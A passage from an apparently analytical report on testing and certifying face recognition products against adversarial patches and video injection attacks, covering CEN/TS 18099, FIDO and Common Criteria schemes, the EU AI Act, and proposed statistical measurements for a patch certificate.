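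If a product works with different cameras, the draft requires the laboratory to attack it with the lowest-resolution camera the vendor allows. This is a sensible worst case for masks, because a poor camera conceals their flaws. But using that camera may also blur a patch's fine detail and make the product look safer than it would be with a better one.

The draft has since become a technical specification, CEN/TS 18212-5, valid from 1 July 2026 (CEN's *Personal identification* (2026)). The published version may differ from the 2024 draft, including in its scores. Work on turning the specification into a full European standard began on 31 August 2026, according to *Personal identification* from DIN, the German standards institute. A revision of ISO/IEC 19989-3 has been under way since March 2026 (DIN's *Information security*). Standards committees could use both projects to add adversarial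 patches to the standards.

A related standard, ISO/IEC 19792, was revised in 2025. The first edition, from 2009, set out general principles for evaluating the security of biometric systems and left concrete test methods to other documents. A vendor's reference to this standard therefore does not show that anyone tested the system against patches.

### Does the result depend on the evaluator?

Critics of open-ended evaluation can point out that its results depend on the evaluator as well as the product. In 2021, an evaluator who knew only the simplest pixel method would have found Face++ safe against dodging, but one who knew GenAP would have defeated it in most cases.

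Limited time makes the problem worse. The draft's profile for PAD products allows five days for a basic-level evaluation and requires at least 2,000 attack trials, or about 400 a day. A high-level evaluation lasts at least 30 days and includes at least 5,000 trials, or up to 167 a day. Unless a laboratory adds time or staff, either schedule leaves hardly any time to develop a new transfer attack.

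Defenders of AVA can reply that a fixed test also depends on skill, that of the people who wrote the list. Its results are more consistent because every laboratory omits the same attacks. If the list lacks an effective method, 20 laboratories can test a vulnerable product and all conclude that it is safe. Only an evaluator who is free to try attacks outside the list can discover the mistake.

This reply is a convincing reason to require AVA, but it doesn't make a pass reliable. If an evaluator defeats the product, others can confirm the weakness by repeating the attack, however the evaluator found it, but a failed attempt shows only that this team didn't succeed with its methods in the time available. For example, the security firm Citadelo spent 16 days trying to bypass Innovatrics' identity verification software by feeding manipulated video directly into it. Biometric Update reports that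 the attempts failed, but a different team, or the same team with more time, might have succeeded.

Certification bodies could reduce this dependence on skill by giving every laboratory the same deliberately weakened product and checking which laboratories find a working patch. They could also require the vendor to give the evaluator access to the recognition network. The draft already describes an interface that lets a laboratory submit stored photos and read the comparison results, which would be enough for query-based attacks on the network. But its worked-out profiles omit this test to save time and money, and accept error rates for ordinary comparisons from a third-party evaluation such as NIST's.

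## European rules on injection attacks and adversarial examples

A Common Criteria evaluator may try an adversarial patch, but no European rule requires it. European rules now require certain identity services to have their products tested by the end of 2026 against injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the system. The EU's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the threats that some face recognition systems must withstand, but no comparable test exists for them.

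### How an injection attack works

The ISO/IEC standards distinguish nine points where someone could attack a biometric system. Presentation attacks happen at the first, in front of the camera. Injection attacks happen at the second, where the attacker replaces the recording after the camera makes it and before the software computes an embedding.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), a proposal for an international standard on these attacks, separates the injection instrument from the injection method. The instrument is the false recording, such as a deepfake video of the victim. The method is how the attacker gets it into the system. On a computer, this can be as simple as using a virtual webcam, a program that other software treats as a real camera. A phone usually takes more work. The attacker may have to remove the operating system's restrictions ("rooting") and intercept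 the app's requests to the camera, or run the app on a computer that imitates a phone.

Defences can target either the attack's method or its instrument. To stop the method, a product can look for virtual cameras and rooted phones, or protect the camera's data cryptographically. To stop the instrument, it can look for traces of editing, such as unusual blur around the mouth, or ask the user to move their head. The proposal recommends using both kinds of defence.

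An attacker could also inject a video with an adversarial patch edited into it. Printing, lighting and the camera lens wouldn't degrade the pattern, so the high success rates from tests on image files would be more realistic than for a printed patch. The attacker wouldn't need a patch, because faint noise over the whole face, which nobody can wear, is just as easy to inject.

The proposal's definitions could cover adversarial examples. An instrument may be a recording that the attacker has altered to impersonate a victim or to hide the original characteristics (dodging). A set of videos altered by the same method would form a species. However, the proposal's examples are genuine recordings, combinations of recordings, deepfakes and AI-generated faces, not adversarial patterns.

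Even if a laboratory injected such patterns, it might learn little about patches that people wear. A product that detects the virtual camera can reject the video whatever it shows. A worn patch reaches the software through the real camera, so there is no virtual camera or rooted phone to detect.

### From early guidance to CEN/TS 18099

According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, Germany's cybersecurity agency and the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) examined injection attacks as early as 2021. French, Spanish and German agencies wrote guidance that mentioned these attacks, but laboratories had no common standard for testing. The European standards body CEN published one in November 2024, the technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099).

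The first certificate followed within weeks, when the French laboratory CLR Labs certified Unissey's product, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive Injection Attack Detection certification*. In August 2025, Keyless claimed the first certificate at the specification's High level, as Biometric Update's *Keyless’ High-level biometric IAD test by CLR Labs first in deepfake protection* reports.

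One likely reason for this speed is that CLR Labs, the laboratory behind the first tests, also helped write the rules. Its director, Kévin Carta, edited the European specification and is listed as project leader in the ISO/IEC proposal. CLR Labs therefore knew the method before the specification went on sale. It also had a large influence on both the rules and the early results, which makes tests by other laboratories more valuable.

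The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. In February 2026, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories expected it to need almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. The FIDO Alliance has meanwhile added requirements on injection attacks to its certification of biometric components, according to the same article.

### How a product passes

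Evaluators score each injection attack by how much effort it takes, much as they do under Common Criteria. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of iBeta says that Level 2 (Substantial) covers attacks scoring up to 39, and Level 3 (High) covers those scoring up to 49. Each level's test also includes the easier attacks from the levels below. Yambay considers this method fairly future-proof, because an attack that becomes easier gets a lower score and moves into the lower-level tests.

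Ingenium Biometrics Laboratories' *FaceTec Ingenium Level 5 Pass Letter* (2025) describes an evaluation that took 30 working days, including 4 to prepare the instruments and 20 to carry out the attacks. The laboratory also had to run at least 300 genuine transactions, and the product could reject no more than 15% of them, a generous limit that would let it turn away one genuine user in seven.

The specification apparently leaves the laboratory some choice of attacks. The EAB's experts are still discussing a minimum list of injection methods for the international standard. Ingenium counts 20 instruments in its letter. CLR Labs' certification department used at least 15 types of instrument and three injection methods to certify Persona's Android software at the High level, according to Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard*. Laboratories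 therefore agree on what a species is and how to score an attack, but not on a fixed set of attacks.

### The 900 attempts on Idemia's product

*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, October 2026) describes a Level 2 test of Idemia Public Security's injection attack detection. BixeLab made 900 attempts with ten attack species, and none succeeded. The product made two errors in 300 genuine transactions.

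Burt's account does not make clear whether the 900 attempts include the 300 genuine transactions. They probably do, judging by BixeLab's earlier test of an Aware product. ID Tech Wire (2026) describes that test as 900 scenarios, of which 600 were attacks using ten species and four injection methods. *Aware’s Intelligent Liveness Blocks 600 Injection Attacks, Achieves 0% Error Rate*, a news item for investors, reports 300 genuine transactions in addition to the 600 attacks. Idemia's product most likely faced 600 attacks as well, since its test had the same laboratory, total and number of species.

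By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.33% with 900 attacks and 0.5% with 600. If BixeLab divided its attacks evenly among species, the bounds for a single species would be 3.3% and 4.9%.

As in the spoofing tests, repetitions may add little information, because an app that fails to detect a virtual camera once will probably fail again. If BixeLab combined each of the ten species in the Aware test with each of the four methods, there were 40 combinations. If the outcome is always the same within a combination, the upper bound rises to about 7%.

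Other published results look similar. Biometric Update reports figures for HyperVerge in *HyperVerge passes BixeLab IAD and Level 3 PAD evaluations* and for Innovatrics in *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

| Product | Laboratory | Level | Attacks | Successful attacks | Errors on genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | BixeLab | not stated | 600 | 0 | 0% |
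| HyperVerge | BixeLab | Level 2 | 630 | 0 | not stated |
| Idemia | BixeLab | Level 2 | probably 600 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Innovatrics | CLR Labs | High | not stated | 0 | 1.3% |

Vendors have little reason to announce failed tests, so a table of announcements can't show how many products fail or how demanding the tests are.

Laboratory accreditation has also lagged behind. In an October 2025 letter about a FaceTec product, the laboratory BixeLab noted that NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, did not accredit injection tests under CEN/TS 18099. BixeLab repeated this in 2026 for a test of Advance.AI. Biometric Update reports that the test was "in close alignment" with the specification but not accredited.

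There is no sign that NVLAP has changed its position since. *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026) reports a growing number of qualified laboratories, but a laboratory accredited for spoofing tests can offer injection tests without being accredited for them. The later report on HyperVerge still describes its injection test only as aligned with CEN/TS 18099.

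### The end-2026 deadline

Most of the legal demand for these tests comes from the rules for qualified trust service providers. These companies provide electronic signatures, certificates and similar services that have special legal status under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. Before issuing a certificate, a provider must verify the customer's identity, and many do so remotely by comparing a selfie video with an identity document.

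ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, sets out how to do identity proofing in its specification TS 119 461. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) describes three kinds of test that qualified trust service providers need by the end of 2026, covering presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of face matching. Qoobiss, a Romanian vendor preparing for the tests, adds that providers must repeat them at least every two years. To issue qualified certificates, providers need the Extended level of identity proofing, which requires an injection test at the High level of CEN/TS 18099.

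This deadline is separate from 21 May 2026, when providers had to align with the revised eIDAS regulation. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* describes the EU's new digital identity wallets as a further source of demand for testing, because they need secure remote enrolment. An implementing regulation adopted in April refers to the injection specification for this purpose. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports that Veridas, another vendor, expects banks to need such tests as well once new anti-money-laundering rules apply on 10 July 2027.

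EU rules refer to ETSI's specification, which refers to CEN's, and a laboratory applies CEN's specification to the product. The law itself therefore does not have to describe a virtual camera or a deepfake. If any of these steps were missing, a provider would not know what evidence to produce.

None of the three tests requires an adversarial patch. The accuracy test uses ordinary faces, and the spoofing test follows ISO/IEC 30107-3, which allows but doesn't require a laboratory to include patches among its attacks. A provider can therefore meet the deadline even if no one has tested its product against a patch.

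### What the AI Act requires against adversarial examples

Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

The article then names several attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act calls these adversarial examples or model evasion. A transfer patch fits this description whether it is worn or edited into a video, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the input or what they knew about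 the model.

Article 15 does not specify an attack success rate, a number of attempts or a list of attacks. The measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A provider could argue that PAD and a strict threshold are enough, and an assessor could not cite a figure from the article to dispute this. Under the article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

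Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system. Buyers may be able to learn from them which attacks the provider tried. But a general statement about spoofing tests might satisfy the rule without mentioning patches, at least until a standard specifies what robustness means for face recognition.

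Amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, providers of these systems don't have to comply with Article 15.

### Face login is not on the high-risk list

Annex III includes remote biometric identification, where other laws permit it. The Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The annex excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

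| Use of face recognition | High-risk as biometric identification? |
|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank | no |
| Comparing a selfie with an identity document | no |
| Opening a door after an employee steps up to a camera and the system searches the staff list | probably not, since the employee takes an active part |
| Searching a crowd for people on a watchlist | yes |

A separate entry on border control covers systems that recognise or identify people, but exempts the verification of travel documents. An automated gate that only compares a traveller with their passport photo is therefore probably not high-risk either.

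The exclusion makes sense if the main concern is surveillance, because people who unlock their own phones know that the system is checking them. It is odd for security, because attackers gain most from impersonating someone with a patch at logins and remote identity checks, which Article 15 doesn't cover. The systems it covers are mainly those where a person would wear a patch to avoid recognition. Resistance to this kind of dodging would therefore be central to any test under the Act, although FIDO sets no limits for it and CEN's draft had no separate test for it.

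Some systems outside the high-risk list must still meet other rules, such as ETSI's for trust service providers. Those rules require tests against spoofing and injection but do not mention adversarial examples, so a remote identity check can undergo detailed testing without being explicitly required to resist an adversarial patch.

### When an outside body must assess the system

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, Article 43 lets providers check their own compliance. But providers of biometric systems may choose to do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. If the police or immigration and asylum authorities intend to use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified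 body.

Without a standard, there is therefore more outside scrutiny, but the notified body has no agreed method to follow. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after other means have proved insufficient.

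A notified body with access to the model could run white-box tests without guessing which surrogate models an attacker might use. But the Act doesn't require such tests, and a body without specialists in adversarial attacks may not think to run them.

Certificates for these systems can last up to four years, while ETSI's rules set a two-year interval between tests. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but a new attack on an unchanged system, such as GenAP against Face++, does not automatically trigger one.

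Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided that the scheme's reference is in the EU's *Official Journal*. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers. The EU already has a scheme based on Common Criteria, but a certificate that covered only photos, videos and masks would not create a presumption about adversarial patches. FIDO and CEN/TS 18099 certificates create no presumption under this article because they do not belong to an EU cybersecurity scheme.

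### Drafts without a pass mark

A European standard counts as harmonised under the AI Act only after the Commission has requested it and published its reference in the *Official Journal*. Providers who follow it can presume that they meet the requirements it covers. Neither CEN/TS 18099 nor CEN's specification for face recognition products has this status.

The Commission asked CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including robustness and cybersecurity. The committees missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft reached public enquiry in October 2025. This draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management and does not specify how a laboratory should test a patch. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties.

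Two other drafts, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, are more relevant to Article 15. Neither appears to have become a harmonised standard yet, and no harmonised European standard appears to include a test method or pass mark for adversarial examples against face recognition.

The finished documents may not supply one either. They must cover every kind of high-risk AI, from software that ranks job applicants to cameras that search crowds, so they are more likely to describe how providers should identify threats and choose tests than to specify how many pairs of printed glasses to test. A separate biometrics standard would have to specify those details, as CEN/TS 18099 does for injection attacks.

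### What patches still lack

Injection attacks became testable once four things were in place. Patches have some of the same foundations, but in a much weaker form.

| | Injection attacks | Adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed species | shared definitions and examples, with a minimum list of methods under discussion | existing definitions would fit, but neither the examples for injection tests nor FIDO's list includes a patch |
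| Protocol | CEN/TS 18099, with scores for attacks and a minimum number of genuine transactions | research methods such as FaceSec and RobFace, with no agreed pass mark |
| Laboratories | CLR Labs, BixeLab, Ingenium and iBeta offer tests | no laboratory appears to offer a standard test |
| Legal demand | ETSI's rules for trust service providers, by the end of 2026 | Article 15 for remote identification, from December 2027 |

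The biggest gap is the lack of a common protocol for testing adversarial patches. Laboratories had tested masks and photos for years and could learn to inject video, but buyers could not compare their results without common rules. The AI Act creates a legal demand for patch testing without providing such rules, and only for some systems.

Yambay describes the US$25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong as a turning point in how seriously companies took injection attacks. No comparable fraud using an adversarial patch has become public. Standards committees may reasonably give priority to attacks that criminals are known to use.

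Counts of injection attacks are less persuasive. Two Biometric Update articles draw on the same 2026 market report, but one gives a forecast of more than 300 million attacks in 2028 and the other more than 4 billion by 2028. Even if the second figure is a running total, the two are inconsistent at the 57% annual growth rate that the first article also cites.

Injection attacks are also easier to test than patches. A laboratory can often see whether its virtual camera has delivered the video to the app, so it knows whether the injection worked before the product's defences responded. When a patch fails, the tester can't easily tell whether the product is robust or the pattern was badly computed. A protocol for patches would need a way to check the strength of the attack, and copying CEN/TS 18099 would not provide one.

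Time is also short. About three years passed between the early German work on injection attacks in 2021 and the European specification in November 2024. If work on a specification for patches began at the end of 2026 and took as long, the specification would be ready around the end of 2029, two years after Article 15 starts to apply to remote biometric identification.

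## The cases compared, and the measurements a patch certificate needs

No existing scheme certifies face recognition against patches computed on other models, but several methods described so far could supply part of such a certificate.

| Method | Access it requires | Who chooses the attacks | What a pass establishes | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSec and RobFace | match decisions alone for RobFace, the full network for FaceSec's strongest attacks | the researchers | how often the tested image files fool the software | no set date |
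| PatchCleanser | the defended system's answers to masked photos | nobody, because the proof covers every patch up to a stated size | no such patch can change the decision on the certified photos | when the software changes |
| FIDO | the complete product, plus comparison software from the vendor | the laboratory, with FIDO's approval | each of 14 attack species stayed within the limit | after three years for identity checks, plus six months' grace |
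| Common Criteria | the complete product and its documentation | the evaluator, who must also look for new attacks | the evaluator found no working attack within the stated attack potential | after five years by default |
| Injection tests under CEN/TS 18099 | the app and the devices it runs on | the laboratory | the product withstood the injections the laboratory tried | no set date, but trust service providers must retest every two years |

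PatchCleanser's proof goes no further than the matching decision. The laboratories test the whole product, but only against the attacks they try. A patch certificate would therefore need tests of the complete product, and a proof where one exists.

### Eight measurements

A patch certificate would need more than one number, because a product can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) similarly reports that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

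Most of the measurements below come from existing standards and research. This report combines them into one set, which no standards body has adopted.

| Measurement | Definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at a stated FMR | share of patched faces that the recognition network matches to the victim, at a threshold whose FMR the tester has measured on ordinary faces | research on patches |
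| IAPAR with patches | share of impersonation attempts with a worn patch that the complete product accepts | ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
| Worst result | highest success rate for any tested combination of attack class and surrogate models | FIDO's limit per species, here extended to surrogates |
| Success beyond a control patch | success rate of the patch minus that of an equally large patch with an unoptimised pattern | controls in a few research papers |
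| Dodging rate | share of attempts in which the product fails to match the wearer to their own record | ISO/IEC 30107-3 and research on patches |
| Genuine users rejected | FRR with the same threshold and PAD settings as in the attack tests | FIDO |
| Attacker cost | attack potential of the cheapest attack that worked | Common Criteria |
| Certified accuracy | share of test photos with a correct decision that no patch up to a stated size can change | PatchCleanser |

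The IAPAR alone would not show how much a product depends on PAD. If a patch fools the recognition network in 40% of attempts but the complete product in only 1%, the product becomes vulnerable as soon as the operator loosens PAD.

A product could also withstand attacks with patterned glasses by rejecting everyone who wears glasses. The laboratory should therefore report the FRR separately for genuine users who wear ordinary glasses, and do the same for any other accessory that resembles a tested patch.

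### Why the average is not enough

FIDO Alliance's public list, *fido certified products*, shows how an average can hide the worst case. It gives a single IAPAR of 1.76% for an identity check from the company Candour, which matches 37 successes in the 2,100 attacks of FIDO's standard test. The list does not show how the successes were distributed over the 14 attack species. The worst species succeeded 2% of the time if they were spread evenly, or 6.7% if they were concentrated in as few species as FIDO's limit allows.

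For patches, the laboratory should measure a separate rate for each attack class $c$ and each set of surrogates $s$, and the certificate should state the highest:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}} = \max_{c,\,s}\ \text{ASR}(c,s)$$

The highest of many measured rates tends to be too high, because it is often partly due to chance. Suppose the true rate is 3% for each of 14 combinations, and the laboratory makes 150 independent attempts with each. The chance that at least one combination shows a rate of 6% or more is then about 42%. To correct for this, the laboratory can retest the combination with the highest rate on new wearers and report both results.

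### Choosing surrogates and attack methods

The choice of surrogate alone can change a success rate more than tenfold. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared ordinary surrogates with robust ones, which had been trained to resist attacks. The targets were image classifiers, not face recognition networks. Against Swin-L, a highly robust target, one attack method succeeded in 0.53% of cases with an ordinary surrogate and in 8.16% with a robust one. Another method's success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

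Against an undefended target, however, the ordinary surrogates did better, by an average of 35 percentage points. A laboratory that doesn't know how the vendor trained its network therefore needs both kinds of surrogate.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a more systematic way to choose surrogates. The tester feeds the same pictures to the product's network and to candidate surrogates, and compares their internal responses using a measure called CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. The tester then picks at least one surrogate similar to the product (a CKA of about 0.55 or more) and at least one dissimilar to it (about 0.35 or less). The similar surrogate should produce attacks that transfer well, while the dissimilar one may reveal weaknesses that the similar one misses. They recommend using more than two surrogates and suggest five or more.

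The proposal would suit a certification scheme, because the vendor could compute the CKA scores without handing over the network. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so it is unclear whether this choice finds stronger attacks than a random one. Their thresholds come from general image networks, and they advise testers to adjust the thresholds for each application. They also announce regression-based estimates of the risk but give no formula.

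Other selection rules rest on limited evidence too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends surrogates sensitive to only a small set of pixels, because systems with similar defences tend to share those weak points. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks transfer from it, but it compared only about ten surrogates, one from each tenth of its ranking, too few to rule out a moderate link. Until there is better evidence, a varied set of surrogates is the safest choice.

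Testers have more guidance on attack methods. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* covers more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorts them into six groups:

- better ways to calculate the gradient
- random transformations of the picture during optimisation
- different objectives
- image generators, as in GenAP
- changes to the surrogate model
- combinations of several surrogates

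A laboratory could require at least one strong method from each group. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) benchmarks more than 30 methods it could choose from. Both papers deal mainly with image classification, so the laboratory would have to adapt the methods to worn patches and face matching.

### Control patches

A control patch has the same size, shape and position as the tested patch but an unoptimised pattern. Some published results look quite different when compared with such a control. The table uses figures from the tests on image files described earlier. The control for GaP was a strip of another person's forehead, and for GenAP it was a cut-out of the victim's eye region.

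| Attack and target | Patch | Control | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaP, dodging on ArcFace | 80.7% | 5.7% | 75.0 |
| GaP, dodging on FaceNet | 86.4% | 68.2% | 18.2 |
| GenAP, impersonation on CosFace | 58.25% | 37.00% | 21.25 |
| GenAP, impersonation on Face++ | 34.25% | 24.25% | 10.00 |

A patch can succeed without optimisation by covering part of the face or by adding features from another face. A laboratory should therefore use two controls: a plain patch to measure the first effect, and a cut-out from an image of another face to measure the second. The same people should wear the controls and the tested patch, in random order and under the same light.

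The pass mark should still apply to the full success rate. If a cut-out of the victim's eyes gets an attacker into an account 24% of the time, the bank has a serious problem even though the attacker optimised nothing. The difference between the optimised patch's success rate and the cut-out's only shows how much the optimisation added.

If the patch does no better than the controls, the product may be robust, or the patch may be badly made. To tell which, the laboratory can try the whole batch of patches on a reference network that was not used to optimise them. If the batch does no better than the controls there either, the attack was probably too weak for the test to count. Unlike FIDO's quality check, this check should not be used to discard individual patches.

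No certification scheme appears to require control patches. The closest published proposal is in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which notes that common tests of transfer attacks can overestimate success because they let each pixel change by up to 16 of 255 steps and count any wrong answer as a success. The paper repeats its comparison under stricter rules designed to exclude successes that come from heavy distortion or an overly easy goal.

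### Counting dodging separately

Dodging and impersonation need separate rates because the same event can be a success for one and a failure for the other.

The FIDO Alliance allows a laboratory to stop testing a material if the product doesn't respond to it at all. The laboratory must try at least three objects first, and then records an IAPAR of 0%. In a dodging test, the same lack of response would mean an attack success rate of 100%.

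A combined rate such as RobFace's would not show the difference between impersonation and dodging. If attacks succeeded in 2 of 100 impersonation attempts and 60 of 100 dodging attempts, the combined rate would be 31%.

### Two kinds of error

A measured success rate can be wrong because the laboratory made too few attempts or because it did not try the best attack. Let $\hat p_a$ be the measured rate for the tested attack $a$, $p_a$ its true rate, and $p^*$ the true rate of the best attack that somebody without access to the product could compute. Then

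$$p^* - \hat p_a = \underbrace{(p_a - \hat p_a)}_{\text{too few attempts}} + \underbrace{(p^* - p_a)}_{\text{untested attacks}}$$

Statistics can put a limit on the first term, and more attempts make it smaller, but repeating the same attack does not change the second term.

The error from untested attacks can be much larger than the sampling error. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) re-examined PixelDefend, a defence that alters a picture before the network classifies it. The original evaluation reported 75% accuracy under attack, but stronger attacks reduced this to below 10%. A test on 10,000 pictures would have had a sampling error of less than one percentage point, while the error from untested attacks was more than 65 points.

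The same paper warns that such a defence can appear robust to transfer attacks only because its weaknesses differ from those of the original network.

Cox and Bunzel argue that complete testing against transfer attacks is infeasible. They cite research suggesting that the inputs that fool a network form large connected regions, and that the regions of different networks overlap, so a tester would have to map all the overlaps. This argument is convincing. They also rely on a proof that training a classifier on data with outliers is computationally hard, but that is a different problem, and the proof doesn't establish how hard it would be to cover the attacks on one product.

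Their conclusion also applies to testing, not to proofs. For photos that pass PatchCleanser's check, the second term is zero within the certified class of patches.

### Three hundred attempts by fifteen people

Even the error from too few attempts is easy to underestimate. Suppose 15 people each wear a patch and try 20 times to get into a victim's account, and none of the 300 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the attack's success rate.

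But attempts by the same person are rarely independent. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of attempts, $m$ is the number per wearer, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts by the same wearer, which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the 300 attempts count as $300/(1+19\times0.3)$, or about 45, independent attempts, and the bound rises to nearly 7%.

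| Correlation within each wearer | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

When there are no successes, the formula is only an approximation, because the bound also depends on how vulnerability varies between wearers. With a correlation of 0.3, a direct calculation gives a bound of about 6% if some wearers can never succeed and the others all succeed at the same rate, and about 3.4% if vulnerability varies smoothly (a beta-binomial model). The higher figure is safer to put on a certificate, since the published attacks often work for some pairs of people and fail for others.

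The laboratory can't estimate the correlation from a test in which the patch never works. It could instead use a patch that sometimes works, for instance on a weaker product, and state the assumption next to the bound.

More attempts by the same 15 people would hardly lower the bound. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number would count as only 50 independent attempts, and the bound would still be 5.8%. If 60 people made five attempts each, the total would still be 300, but the bound would fall to 2.2%.

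FIDO's rules account for this problem when a laboratory measures the FAR and FRR. The laboratory repeatedly draws a random sample of the test subjects, then a sample of each person's transactions, and recalculates the rate each time. The spread of the results reflects differences between people. If nobody is rejected in a test of 25 genuine users, FIDO counts 25 comparisons, even though each person makes ten transactions.

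FIDO does not require the same care for the IAPAR, but a patch test could adopt both rules. Resampling would work only if some attacks succeed, because resampling only failed attacks always gives a rate of zero.

### What the certificate should disclose

Existing schemes disclose some of what a buyer would need. A FIDO Alliance (2024) policy requires a certificate to name the product version, the test environment, and the level with its IAPAR limit. The certificate issued to iProov for an identity check (FIDO Alliance, 2024) reports a FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%, but not which attack species the laboratory used. FIDO's public list adds the software version, 9.0.3, but not the species or the threshold.

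A Common Criteria certificate must always come with a certification report and the product's security target, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*.

A patch certificate could look like this invented example:

| Item | Entry | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | app version 4.2.1 on two named phone models | everyone |
| Threshold | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | everyone |
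| Surrogate models | eight networks with five different architectures, some of them trained to resist attacks | everyone, but only the certification body gets the names |
| Patch areas | forehead, nose and eyeglass frame; nothing over the mouth | everyone |
| Wearers | 60, with five attempts each per combination | everyone |
| Worst impersonation result | 0 of 300; upper bound 2.2% with an assumed correlation of 0.3 | everyone |
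| Worst dodging result | 41%, compared with 22% for the better control patch | everyone |
| Genuine users rejected | 3%, or 5% of those with ordinary glasses | everyone |
| Cheapest attack that worked | dodging with public code, 9 points | everyone |
| Certified accuracy | none, because the product has no provable defence | everyone |
| Patches and code | stored by the laboratory | the certification body |
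| Validity | tested in March 2027, valid for one year | everyone |

The certificate gives the threshold as an FMR because the similarity score itself would mean little to a buyer. A score of 0.40 may be strict for one network and loose for another.

### Expiry and retesting

Expiry dates in existing schemes have little to do with progress in attacks. iProov's certificate runs from July 2024 to January 2028, which corresponds to FIDO's standard three years and a six-month grace period. (The FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* now lists a separate policy for face verification, so the rules for new certificates may differ.)

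Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (2021), certificates are valid for five years by default and then move to an archive. SOG-IS, a group of European authorities, uses the same default and describes the period as administrative and not linked to the product's resistance to attacks.

PSA Certified, a scheme for connected devices, sets no expiry date for its certificates. It warns that confidence in a certificate declines over time and recommends that holders consider renewing every year.

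A fixed period alone would not work well for patches, because a much stronger attack, as GenAP was against Face++, can appear at any time. A patch certificate should therefore also list events that trigger a retest:

- a change to the face detector, alignment, recognition network, PAD or threshold
- a new camera
- a new attack that clearly outperforms the tested methods on a set of reference networks
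- public code that makes a known attack much cheaper

Some of these triggers already exist. FIDO's 2024 policy requires vendors of identity checks to analyse the impact of a significant software update or a newly found software vulnerability, and FIDO then decides whether a new test is needed. But it is unclear whether a new way to compute adversarial patches counts as a software vulnerability.

The EU's scheme based on Common Criteria has a rule that fits better. A European Commission regulation (2025) calls for re-evaluation after major changes to a product or its environment, and states that a change in the threat environment could require a reassessment even if the product is unchanged. A new transfer attack would clearly be such a change. If the product fails the reassessment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue one with a different scope.

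Retesting does not always have to start over. For some software changes in login devices, FIDO lets the laboratory rerun recordings from the earlier test if the vendor never received them. Rerunning recordings of patch attacks would quickly show whether the old attacks work on the new version. Testing new attacks would still require new patches and people to wear them.

Buyers also need to hear about a failed retest. Under its policy, FIDO removes a suspended product from the public list but doesn't announce the suspension, so a buyer who checked the list a year earlier may not notice.

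### Does disclosure help attackers?

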